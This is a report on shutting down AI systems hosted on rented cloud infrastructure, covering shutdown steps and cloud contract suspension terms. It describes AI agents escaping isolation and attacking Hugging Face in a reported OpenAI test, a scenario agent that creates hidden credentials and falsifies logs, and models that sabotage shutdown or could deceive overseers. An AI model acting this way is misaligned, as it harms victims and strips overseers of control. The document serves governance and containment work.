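# Shutting down an AI system hosted on commercial cloud infrastructure

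## What has to be stopped, and who is in a position to stop it

Companies that build advanced AI systems often do not own the computers those systems run on. A large model needs data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, and many developers rent this computing power because of the cost of building their own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls the firms that rent it out "compute providers". A compute provider supplies the chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and its customers use them remotely. Shutting down a hosted AI system therefore means stopping it on machines that belong to someone else, or cutting it off from whatever it is acting on. Several companies stand between the developer and the electricity supply, and each can switch off something different.

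Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. The developer rents computers from two general cloud companies and one that specializes in AI chips. One of the developer's agents (an AI model set up to carry out tasks by itself, using tools, accounts and other computers) starts breaking into other companies' systems without being told to.

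*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), describes an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can therefore block an attack on its own systems without knowing whose machines the attacker runs on.

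### Weights, copies, agents and credentials

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The file does nothing by itself. In this example, all three providers store it so that their machines can load it. Deleting the file does not stop copies that are already running, because they hold the weights in the memory of their chips. It does prevent new copies from starting from that file, but they can still be started from a backup stored elsewhere.

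A running copy is the model loaded onto chips and answering requests. The model's weights take up one terabyte, which is too much for a single chip. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need six chips, so a server with eight chips holds about one copy, and a data centre with 16,000 chips has room for 2,000. Any of these copies may answer the agent's next request, so switching off one does not stop the agent. Switching off all of them would stop it, but would also cut off every paying customer.

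An agent is distinct from the model it uses. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. That program often runs on a different firm's servers from the model. Any text the model produces about resisting shutdown has no effect until the program executes it, and people can stop the program in the same ways as other conventional software.

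Shutting down the program's server stops it there, but a person or another agent can start it again elsewhere. Stopping the model from answering leaves the program running, with its latest instructions already on their way to other systems. The OpenAI agents also depended on a shared store of software components, which ordinary diagrams of hosted systems leave out. They passed messages through it, although they had permission only to read it.

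Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into accounts and services. Cancelling them is often the quickest way to make the agent harmless, but South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that the agent's identity, the record that entitles it to credentials, must also be deleted across every connected system. Agents can also start sub-agents, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for agents, would have the cancellation of one credential invalidate every credential derived from it. That covers keys the developer issued, but a password stolen from a victim is not derived from any of them, so the victim has to cancel it.

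Stopping the agent completely does not undo what it has already done. Perez gives the examples of messages sent, payments made and records changed. In the running example, the list would include any account the agent opened inside a victim's network and any program it left there. Abruptly cutting the power can make the clean-up harder because it may destroy the logs that investigators need to find out what the agent did.

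### Who can switch off what

The developer has the most precise control. It can stop one agent, cancel that agent's keys, close one customer's account or withdraw the model altogether. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the off-switch as a series of graded steps, from limiting the rate of requests, through suspending a customer and retiring a version of the model, to closing the platform. Software firms already sell such controls. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. All these controls work through accounts and software, so they depend on the developer's staff still being able to log in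 and trust what their screens show.

A compute provider has less precise control. It can stop the machines a customer rents, block their network traffic and close the account. Heim and colleagues treat restricting access as one of four roles that compute providers could play in regulating AI, and one of their examples is disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. But the provider knows its customer mainly through billing records and basic data on how the hardware is used. It can see that the developer has rented 4,000 chips, but it cannot readily see which of the programs calling the model is breaking into other companies unless the developer tells it. It can also act only on its own machines, so if the first cloud company cuts the developer off, the second cloud company and the specialist provider go on serving the model.

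The data centre operator runs the building, its power and its cooling. It may be the compute provider itself or the provider's landlord. Its staff can cut the power to a row of machines or pull out network cables. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Hall interviewed Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since you "literally unplug a cable", but thought the same measure almost impossible on a global scale. Even locally, someone has to know which cable to unplug, and a landlord whose tenant is a compute provider will not ordinarily know whose model runs on which machine.

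The chips may belong to a finance company or serve as security for a loan. The owner or lender then has a legal claim to the hardware but normally no way to turn it off. It can try to repossess the chips after a default, but that is far too slow to stop an agent that is already breaking into companies. Chip makers are not much better placed. Perez notes that export controls govern who may acquire chips, not what the chips do afterwards. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

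An electricity utility can disconnect a whole site but not a single tenant within it, and backup power may keep the machines running anyway. Governments cannot shut a system down themselves at any of these points, so they must get somebody else to act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic cut off access itself, and withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

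Perez had two language models code incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity rather than the legal authority. Machine coding of public reports gives only a rough measure, but the result is some evidence that a clear legal power would not be enough. Vermeer told Hall that companies also have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because they lose business when they shut a system down.

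### The six-step ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October, gives the fullest account of the order in which these parties might act. It deals with loss of control in the United States, where "loss of control" means that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. The paper puts disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and costliest response.

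| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer; deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; cancelling credentials | Developer; cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure the developer does not control |
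| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers of internet traffic; internet exchanges; operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one missed path spoils the result, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility; grid operator; government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

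Every step above the first depends on somebody noticing a problem. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required its responders to pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model says the company's monitoring missed half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

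In the running example, the developer has a good chance at the second and third steps, since it rents the machines and can order every authorised copy (one that runs with its permission) to stop. Colgan and colleagues chose a harder case to show how those steps fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control, so the third step is unavailable from the start. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of its access, and it feeds the firm falsified logs.

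Colgan and colleagues see four ways for the earlier steps to fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, its own credentials and monitoring have been turned against it, or the people in charge cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They argue that a capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. This argument about what an adversary would try applies most strongly to systems that do resist, and how many do is uncertain. In the experiments Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, but the scenarios were artificial, and a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations measured resistance to shutdown at about 16%. Colgan and colleagues also state that the ladder applies only to an agent that cannot quickly set itself up on other computers. If an agent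 copies itself faster than people can find it, shutting it down is unlikely to work.

### Suspension and termination

The ladder has no separate step for closing a customer's whole account, which is the action a compute provider is best placed to take. Closing the account would stop every copy and every program the developer runs with that provider, without affecting other customers in the same building. This is more drastic than cancelling an agent's credentials and much narrower than shutting down a facility.

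A provider can suspend a customer's account or terminate it. Suspension temporarily removes access to some or all services while the contract continues. Termination ends the contract, either because the customer broke it (for cause) or without any reason (for convenience), and often takes effect only after a notice period. Suspension is the useful option when an agent is currently attacking other companies. The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party. AWS may terminate the agreement if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days.

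If the provider suspends the account, the one-terabyte file may well stay in its storage, ready to load again once access returns. If it terminates the account, the developer can no longer load the file there and has a strong reason to move it to another provider. A provider that suspends an account must also deal with the machines already running in it. Otherwise it could lock out the developer's engineers, who are best able to stop the agent, while the copies keep answering requests and the agent keeps working.

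## What standard cloud contracts let a provider do

A cloud company breaches its contract if it stops a paying customer's machines without a contractual right to do so. That right usually comes from the provider's standard terms, which the customer accepts by clicking a button or using the service. The largest AI developers negotiate their own agreements, but parts of the standard terms appear in those too. For example, the *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, includes CoreWeave's acceptable use policy as an exhibit. An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with a provider's machines.

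### Suspension under the AWS agreement

A security risk to a third party is only one of the grounds on which AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice. Section 4.1 of the current AWS agreement, dated 1 June 2026, lists several, and AWS has to "reasonably determine" that at least one applies. Some of the grounds concern how the customer, or one of the customer's own users, is using the service:

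- the use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to any third party;
- it could harm AWS's systems or those of another AWS customer;
- it could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability;
- it could be fraudulent.

The others apply when the customer materially breaches the agreement, fails to pay, or stops doing business normally, including through bankruptcy.

Most of the grounds about use require only that the harm *could* happen. In the running example, the agent is already breaking into other companies, so AWS could apply these grounds as written. The security-risk ground fits best because it covers "any third party", including victims with no connection to AWS. AWS would still need a basis for its determination, such as a victim's complaint that traces the attack to machines in the developer's account.

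The notice requirement hardly slows AWS down. AWS can email the address on the account, and the notice takes effect when sent, even if nobody reads it. A post on the AWS website also counts. AWS could therefore suspend the developer overnight, and the engineers on duty might learn of it only when their machines stopped responding. A customer giving notice to AWS must use fax, personal delivery, a courier, or registered or certified mail, and a registered letter takes effect three business days after the customer sends it.

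AWS may suspend "any portion or all" of the services. If it knew which rented machines ran the agent's program, it could stop those and leave running the copies of the model that serve paying customers. It can also suspend a single end user, a person or firm that reaches the service through the developer's account. That is harder in practice because usually only the developer knows who these users are.

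When AWS suspends a customer's "right to access or use" the services, it may stop machines that are already running, since a running machine is using the service. Section 4 of the agreement doesn't require AWS to stop them, or to preserve logs before doing so. A suspension has no time limit, and AWS does not promise to lift it once the customer has fixed the problem. The customer owes whatever charges AWS bills for the suspension period, although AWS may choose not to bill unless it reinstates the account.

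### Whether the agent's actions count as the customer's

The developer in the example never told its agent to attack anybody, so it might object that the attack was not its use of the service. Section 2.1 of the AWS agreement deals with most of that objection by making the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them. The only exception is activity that AWS caused by breaking the agreement.

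Section 2.1 covers every activity under the customer's account, so it covers what an AI agent does there even if the AI isn't one of the customer's "agents" as the section uses the word. It uses the older legal sense, meaning people or firms acting on someone's behalf.

The suspension clause refers to "your or an End User's use of the Services". Running the program is the developer's use of the service, even when the program does something unexpected, because the developer rented the machines and put the program on them. A lawyer for the developer could still make a weak argument that the clause doesn't cover what the program does unexpectedly. The agreement defines an end user as an individual or entity, and software is probably neither. The lawyer could add that being responsible for an activity is different from having used the service.

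If the argument succeeded, AWS could rely on material breach instead. Section 2.2 requires customers to ensure that neither their content nor the use of it breaks the law or AWS's policies. "Content" includes the software and data a customer uploads and the results the customer computes from them, so it covers the weights, the agent's program and the model's answers.

The rule about accounts can make a customer responsible for an agent that broke into its account. Suppose the agent steals a password from a hospital that uses AWS and starts a program in the hospital's account. The hospital is responsible for that activity under section 2.1, so AWS may suspend the hospital. Suspension might be right if it stops the program from spreading, but the hospital could lose the use of its own systems in the middle of an attack. AWS could also act against the developer if the agent kept directing the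 attack from the developer's machines.

If the agent's program runs at a second cloud company and the model runs at AWS, a victim's logs will show the second company's IP addresses, and AWS will see only a model answering requests. AWS could reasonably determine that those answers pose a security risk, since the agent can't choose its next step without them, but someone would first have to tell AWS that the agent is using the model.

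### Termination and what happens to the weights

AWS can end the agreement on at least 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can also terminate for a material breach that the customer leaves unfixed for 30 days after receiving notice. Section 5.2(b)(ii) lets AWS terminate immediately if it has a ground for suspension and the customer either cannot fix the problem or has not done so within 30 days of being suspended. AWS can also terminate immediately if a supplier of technology behind the services ends or changes its relationship with AWS, or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities".

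Whether a developer can remedy a rogue agent is debatable. AWS can suspend because of the security risk, so a developer that stops the agent, revokes its credentials and shows AWS the logs has probably remedied the problem, even though the victims cannot get their secrets back. If the developer can't find every program the agent started in its account, a remedy would be harder to show, and AWS could say that none exists and terminate the same day. Even if AWS lost that argument, it could keep the suspension in place until the 30 days ended.

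AWS's termination clause covers government requests in unusually broad terms. An official with no power to order a shutdown could request one, and AWS could end the contract immediately without breaching it. AWS could also refuse, since the request would have no legal force. Section 1.4 is stricter about a customer's content, which AWS may give to a government only to comply with the law or a binding order. Government requests are not among the listed grounds for suspension, so an official who wanted a temporary halt would have to persuade AWS that another ground applied, such as a security risk.

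The kind of termination determines what happens to the one-terabyte file of weights. If AWS terminates without cause, it promises not to remove the customer's content for 30 days after the termination date, and lets the customer retrieve it if the customer has paid its bills. Together with the notice period, that gives the developer at least 60 days to copy the file. Copying takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, so termination with notice does almost nothing to contain a model.

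After a termination under section 5.2(b), which covers breaches, unresolved suspensions and government requests, AWS no longer promises to keep the content or let the customer retrieve it, but it doesn't promise to delete it either. The agreement would permit AWS to delete the model's weights the same day or keep them for months.

### How AWS's wording has changed since 2017

AWS used to have more freedom to end a contract. A version of its agreement in a 2017 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed suspension if AWS "determined", rather than "reasonably determined", that a ground existed, and any breach, however minor, was enough. AWS could also terminate immediately for cause wherever it could suspend. In principle, it could end a customer's account, and any promise about the customer's data, with a single email over a late invoice.

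The current wording adds requirements that AWS's determination be reasonable and that an ordinary breach be material before AWS can suspend an account. The bigger change is to termination, because the customer now normally gets 30 days after a suspension to fix the problem. If an agent is attacking other companies, both the old and new versions let AWS suspend the account within minutes, but they differ in how soon AWS can terminate it. AWS's power to terminate at a government's request is unchanged.

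AWS's change log for its *Customer Agreement* doesn't show when AWS narrowed its powers. AWS described several rewrites in 2022 and 2023 as making the agreement easier to read, and its summaries don't include the new test for suspension or the 30 days to remedy a problem. AWS hasn't mentioned AI in any of the summaries since 2015.

### How Google Cloud and CoreWeave compare

Under Google Cloud's terms of service (2025), if Google learns that a customer has breached the acceptable use policy, it notifies the customer and asks for a correction. If the customer hasn't corrected the breach within 24 hours, Google may suspend all or part of the service. It can suspend without waiting if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its own services or another Google customer, if it suspects that an outsider has got into the account, or if the law requires immediate suspension.

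An attack on a hospital that doesn't use Google Cloud doesn't fit neatly into any of these emergency grounds, because Google's wording protects its other customers, while AWS's protects any third party. But section 4.2 also allows Google to suspend a customer immediately for breaking the restrictions in section 3.3, one of which forbids using the service in violation of the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this lets Google suspend immediately for any breach of the policy, without giving the customer 24 hours to correct it. A customer could argue that this reading makes the correction period pointless, and that Google would not have written a clause with no effect. The text supports Google, but a cautious lawyer might still send the 24-hour notice when the victim isn't a Google Cloud customer.

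Google addresses the status of AI agents more directly than AWS does. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy expressly applies to a customer's use of AI agents. It bans illegal activity, violating others' legal rights and distributing malicious software. A developer might argue that it had no such purpose and so never used the service *to* do any of these things, but the sentence about agents makes that defence harder.

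CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) leaves customers less room for argument. Customers are responsible for anyone who uses their account, with or without permission. CoreWeave may, in its own "good faith discretion", suspend or terminate service even when the violation was unintentional or the customer never authorised it. The policy forbids unauthorised access to any computer system and connecting to any network without express permission to communicate with it. Read literally, the rule on network connections would cover an agent that only browses the web.

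CoreWeave's standard terms also bar customers from using its services for security research without its prior written consent. That would cover tests of a model's hacking skills, like those OpenAI was running in July 2026. A developer on these terms that ran such a test without consent would be in breach even if no agent escaped.

The table shows the main differences. CoreWeave's rules on payment, reserved machines and deletion come from its *Terms of Service* (2022). The entries for Google include a September 2026 change recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks revisions to companies' terms.

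| | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for suspension | Security risk to AWS or any third party; possible harm to other customers, liability or fraud; material breach; non-payment; insolvency | Breach of the use policy or other restrictions; threat to Google or its customers; suspected intrusion; legal requirement; late payment or, with some payment methods, a risk of non-payment | Breach of the use policy, even if unintended; material breach of the terms by a customer with reserved machines; non-payment |
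| Notice | Immediate, by email or website post | 24 hours to correct a breach of the use policy; no advance notice in an emergency | No advance notice for a breach of the use policy |
| Scope | Any part or all of the services, or one end user | All or part of the customer's use | Content, machines, network traffic or all use of the services |
| Duty to restore | None | Google must lift the suspension once the customer or Google has resolved the cause | None |
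| Fate of the data | After termination without cause, AWS keeps it for 30 days; otherwise no promise | Google marks suspended projects for deletion after nine months; termination ends access | CoreWeave may remove content that breaks the policy; after closure, it deletes data if the customer instructs it to |

Suppose the developer's three providers use these three sets of terms, and a hospital that is not a customer of any of them reports the attack at nine on Monday morning. The provider on AWS's terms can suspend the account as soon as it sends an email. The provider on CoreWeave's terms can suspend it without prior notice. The provider on Google's terms can also do so under section 3.3, but must wait until Tuesday morning if it follows the correction procedure. Each provider must first check that the complaint is genuine and that the attack comes from its machines, which may take longer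 than the legal steps.

Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* give the clearest account of what suspension does to running machines. Google shuts down existing workloads, and the users lose access. A project is the container in which a customer groups its machines and storage, so Google can suspend the project that holds the agent's program without suspending another that holds the model. Google emails the customer a link to appeal. After nine months it marks a suspended project for deletion, which takes about another 30 days to complete, although some stored files are deleted much sooner. A suspended developer's weights could therefore remain in Google's storage for most of a year.

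Google's termination rules resemble AWS's. Google Cloud can end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that continuing would break the law. Until September 2026, a customer in material breach always had 30 days to fix the breach. ConductAtlas found that Google can now terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that the breach cannot be fixed, which is close to AWS's test.

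If a customer who has reserved machines in advance violates its terms, CoreWeave can suspend the customer immediately and cancel the order from the end of that month. CoreWeave refunds the unused part of the term, but it recalculates the months already used at its on-demand rates and deducts that charge from the refund.

### What a mistaken suspension costs

If the hospital was wrong about where the attack came from, and AWS had no reasonable basis for suspending the developer, AWS broke the agreement. The developer would still struggle to recover much money, because section 9 of the AWS agreement excludes claims for lost profits, revenue and customers and for the unavailability of the services, which are the losses a mistaken suspension causes. The agreement caps any remaining claim at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to it.

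For a large developer, the exclusions matter far more than the cap. If a developer pays AWS $50 million a month for the affected machines and loses $30 million in sales during a three-day suspension, the cap would be $600 million, but the developer would recover none of the $30 million because the agreement excludes lost revenue. It also couldn't claim service credits, the discounts AWS gives when a service fails to meet its promised availability, because section 4.2 rules them out for any period of suspension.

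The main exception applies to customers in the European Union, for whom AWS's exclusions and cap do not limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS revised these provisions in September 2025. A careless mistake would probably still fall under the ordinary limits, but a suspension that AWS knew to be baseless might not.

Google Cloud and CoreWeave also exclude indirect losses and cap damages at 12 months of payments. Getting the machines running again may matter more to the developer than damages. Google's terms preserve the right to seek a court order. AWS requires most US customers to use arbitration, and the arbitrator can order AWS to take specific actions as well as pay damages. Neither process is likely to be quick enough for a company whose product is offline.

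Doing nothing also carries little financial risk for the provider. The hospital might sue AWS for failing to stop the attack, but the developer has promised to defend AWS and cover its losses from claims about the use of the developer's account. The cap on damages doesn't apply to that promise, so AWS would lose money only if the developer could not pay. In the European Union, the promise does not cover losses that AWS caused by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a provider there that ignored clear evidence of an attack for days would be at greater risk of having to bear the losses itself.

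Standard terms therefore give a provider little legal reason to hesitate before suspending a customer, and little legal reason to hurry.

### What the contracts leave out

None of these terms requires the provider to watch for a rogue agent. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide or maintain the services, or to comply with the law or a binding order. These exceptions allow some investigation of threats to AWS's own systems, but the promise discourages routine searches of what customers run. Google Cloud reserves the right to investigate possible breaches of its use policy, including by reviewing customers' applications and data. CoreWeave reserves a similar right but says it has "no obligation" to use it.

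Google monitors some AI use, mainly on models that it serves to customers. It uses automated tools to look for abuse, and for models that Google Cloud designates as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it stores all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Staff may contact the customer about flagged prompts, and severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. For other models, customers with a separately signed master agreement are exempt from human review by default. The developer in the running example would fall outside this system because it runs its own model on rented machines, and Google's procedure covers the AI services that Google offers.

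Standard cloud contracts allow a provider to suspend a customer but do not require it to. AWS and Google write that they "may" suspend, and CoreWeave states that nothing in its policy obliges it to act at any given time. AWS also keeps its rights if it fails to use them, so it could know about an attack for a month and still suspend the developer later. Google comes closest to a duty, because it commits to notifying a customer once it becomes aware of a breach of its use policy. The victim of an attack cannot enforce these terms against AWS or Google, because both state that outsiders gain no rights under the agreement. AWS makes an exception for those whom the customer has promised to compensate.

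Customers have firmer obligations than providers. Under AWS's terms, a developer that learns of a violation by one of its end users must suspend that user immediately. This duty does not fit the developer's own AI agent, because an end user must be an individual or entity. Google Cloud requires customers to make reasonable efforts to stop unauthorised use and to report it promptly. CoreWeave's customers must report any suspected violation they know about or reasonably should know about. All these duties depend on the developer noticing the problem and on its people still controlling its account.

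No provider commits to deleting a dangerous model's weights. CoreWeave may remove content, including weights, when a customer violates its policy, but it doesn't have to. When a customer closes its account and asks for its data to be deleted, CoreWeave allows a recovery period of up to 30 days and gives itself up to 180 days to comply. AWS promises to keep content for 30 days after an ordinary termination, which would preserve the weights for that time.

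A provider that cuts off the developer has no duty to tell the other two, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from doing so. Google Cloud can share a customer's confidential information only with its own staff, affiliates, subcontractors and advisers, or when legal process requires it. AWS may not disclose a customer's content to third parties, so it could not send a copy of the agent's program to a competitor for comparison. The developer may warn its other providers about its own agent, but it may not disclose the existence or content of its discussions with AWS. CoreWeave has the most freedom, since it may report suspected illegal activity to law enforcement, regulators and "other appropriate third parties".

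None of these terms lists loss of control as a ground for suspension. A provider can still suspend an agent that is attacking people, because the attack is a security risk or a breach of the use policy. The case is harder if the developer's logs show that the model has started ignoring instructions and hiding its work, but it hasn't yet touched anyone else's systems. AWS could argue that the model poses a security risk or could expose somebody to liability. Google would have to believe that its services or customers needed protection. CoreWeave might not be able to point to any violation. The developer can switch off its own machines, but if it refuses, the provider may have to give 30 days' notice or may have no clear right to act.

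The providers could fill this gap quickly, and proposals for emergency clauses already exist. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately, and CoreWeave can amend its terms without telling customers. Google normally waits 30 days before a material change to its cloud platform terms takes effect. But a new clause in the online terms would not reach every developer. Google Cloud's standard terms, for instance, do not apply to a customer that has signed its own version of the agreement.

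## What the largest AI developers have negotiated with their suppliers

A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing power rarely buys it on a supplier's standard online terms. Much of the capacity it wants does not exist yet. Davis Polk's *Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction*, a law firm's note, describes Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity, which Anthropic expects to start using in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would be reckless for a supplier to buy chips and power on that scale for a customer that could leave next month, or for a developer to depend on a supplier that could drop it on 30 days' notice without a reason, as AWS can under its standard terms.

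The two sides therefore negotiate each contract, and the customer usually promises a minimum payment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It owes these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but they fall due only as the suppliers deliver it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If an outage drove them away, Anthropic would still owe the minimums.

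A customer of this size can also negotiate the terms on which its supplier may suspend service. It can ask for narrower grounds, time to fix a problem first, and a promise of prompt restoration, but outsiders can seldom check whether the supplier agreed.

### What securities filings disclose

Most public information about these contracts comes from publicly traded companies. US securities rules require such a company to file its important contracts as exhibits. The rules exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business, except for four categories, one of which is contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent". A company may black out details in a filed contract if they are immaterial and it treats them as private or confidential.

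Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filing's 33 exhibits. They include financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, a credit agreement and a lease of chips, but Rijo's list contains no contract for cloud services and none with SpaceX. Anthropic blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. Its contract with CoreWeave is also private. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) gives only the chief executive's description of it as a "multibillion-dollar contract".

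CoreWeave filed its agreement with OpenAI, with confidential details removed, and a similar one with Meta. The OpenAI agreement is for "bare metal", meaning that OpenAI rents whole physical machines without the provider's software dividing them up. On such machines a provider normally can't pause one program, but it can cut the power or the network. The acceptable use policy attached to the agreement may also let CoreWeave suspend OpenAI without advance notice, though the main agreement could limit that power.

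Some suppliers sell machines instead of renting them out. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists purchase orders and a framework agreement "for the Supply of Goods" among the contracts filed by Cerebras, which makes AI chips. Once the buyer owns the hardware, the seller normally has no service to suspend, so only the buyer or whoever runs the building can switch it off.

### How the SpaceX agreements changed during 2026

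The best-documented deal is between Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot. In early May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic needed the capacity quickly because it had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an eightyfold rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The machines were available within weeks because xAI was using a newer site, Colossus 2.

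Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models acted in ways "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause but noted that the press release did not mention it. Euronews (2026) also found no confirmation that the contract contained it.

SpaceX published the main commercial terms of its agreements with Anthropic on 20 May in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors before a share sale. Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026). Either party may end the agreements "upon 90 days' notice", and the passage does not mention harm to humanity. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) comes from these figures.

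About a week later, Musk said that SpaceX had not committed to three years. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he described a 180-day lease with a 90-day right of cancellation on both sides. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". The Next Web understood the right of cancellation to begin after the 180 days.

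SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June says that after an initial three-month period, either party may give 90 days' notice to end the deal. That adds up to about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the shortest time the deal could last.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had meanwhile asked SpaceX whether it should file the agreements themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, quotes the reply. SpaceX called the agreements ordinary business and argued that it did not substantially depend on them, because it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore used the exit clause to justify keeping the rest of the contract private, including any clause on emergencies.

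The agreements had grown by the time Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. Cape Fear Advisors quote its terms as up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. There are now two agreements, with "initial non-cancelable periods" ending in January 2027 and March 2027, after which either party may cancel on 90 days' written notice. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the total can fall under certain conditions. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November kept the same dates.

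| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | Monthly payment | Earliest exit without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public prospectus | $1.25 billion | 90 days after notice, with no initial period mentioned |
| Late May | Musk's posts on X | Not stated | Probably 180 days after the start |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | About early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's registration statement | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Early April 2027 for one agreement, late May 2027 for the other |

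SpaceX has given other customers similar exit rights. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. According to SpaceX's third-quarter report, its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's argument to the SEC looks weaker after the October changes, because neither party can use the exit clause until 2027 and the payments are much larger. If SpaceX ever has to file the agreements, outsiders will be able to see whether they include a right to reclaim the compute. Neither company has yet published a contract term that matches Musk's statement.

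### The difference between leaving a contract and stopping an agent

The 90-day clause lets either company end the contract for commercial reasons, such as a change in prices or a better use for its money, without evidence of wrongdoing. An emergency suspension would let SpaceX stop some or all of Anthropic's machines within hours because of what was running on them, while the contract stayed in force. The public record includes the 90-day clause but does not show whether SpaceX also has a right of emergency suspension, on what grounds it could use it, or how soon it would have to restore service.

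Suppose the developer in the running example rents from a specialist provider on the October terms, and the hospital reports the attack on 5 December 2026. If the exit were the provider's only power, it would have to wait until January to give notice on the first agreement and until March on the second. The machines could run for almost four more months under the first agreement and almost six under the second, which would give an agent ample time to copy the weights.

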